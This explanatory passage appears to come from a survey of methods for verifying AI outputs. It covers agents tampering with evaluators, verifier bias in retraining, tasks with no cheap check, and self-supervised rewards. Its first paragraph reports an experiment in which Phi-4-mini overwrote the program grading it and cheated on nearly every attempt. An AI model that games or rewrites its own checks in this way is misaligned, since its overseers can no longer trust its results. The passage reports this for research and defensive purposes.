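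An agent that can edit files may also be able to change the program that checks its work. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite this program. By the end of the experiment, it cheated on 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Better tests would not have prevented this, because the agent could replace them, so the evaluator has to run where the agent can't modify it.

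Repeated training also passes a verifier's bias on to the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses models that retrain on their own outputs after a verifier has filtered them. Filtering helps at first, but in the long run the model converges to the verifier's knowledge and reproduces its mistakes.

### Tasks without a cheap check

Chen and colleagues find that the most reliable checks cover the fewest tasks. Proof checkers work only on formal statements, while a model judge can score almost anything. For creative writing, conversation and choosing research questions, they find no check nearly as reliable as running code.

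Existing text is another source of outside evidence. He and colleagues describe methods that hide the next part of a document and reward the model for predicting it, with the author's words as the answer. In another method, DuPO, the model reconstructs its original input from its output. A translation that omits a sentence, for example, makes the original harder to recover. These rewards need no new labels, but they measure only part of what people want. A model can earn them by correctly predicting a false statement in a document, or by producing a clumsy translation that preserves every detail of the original.
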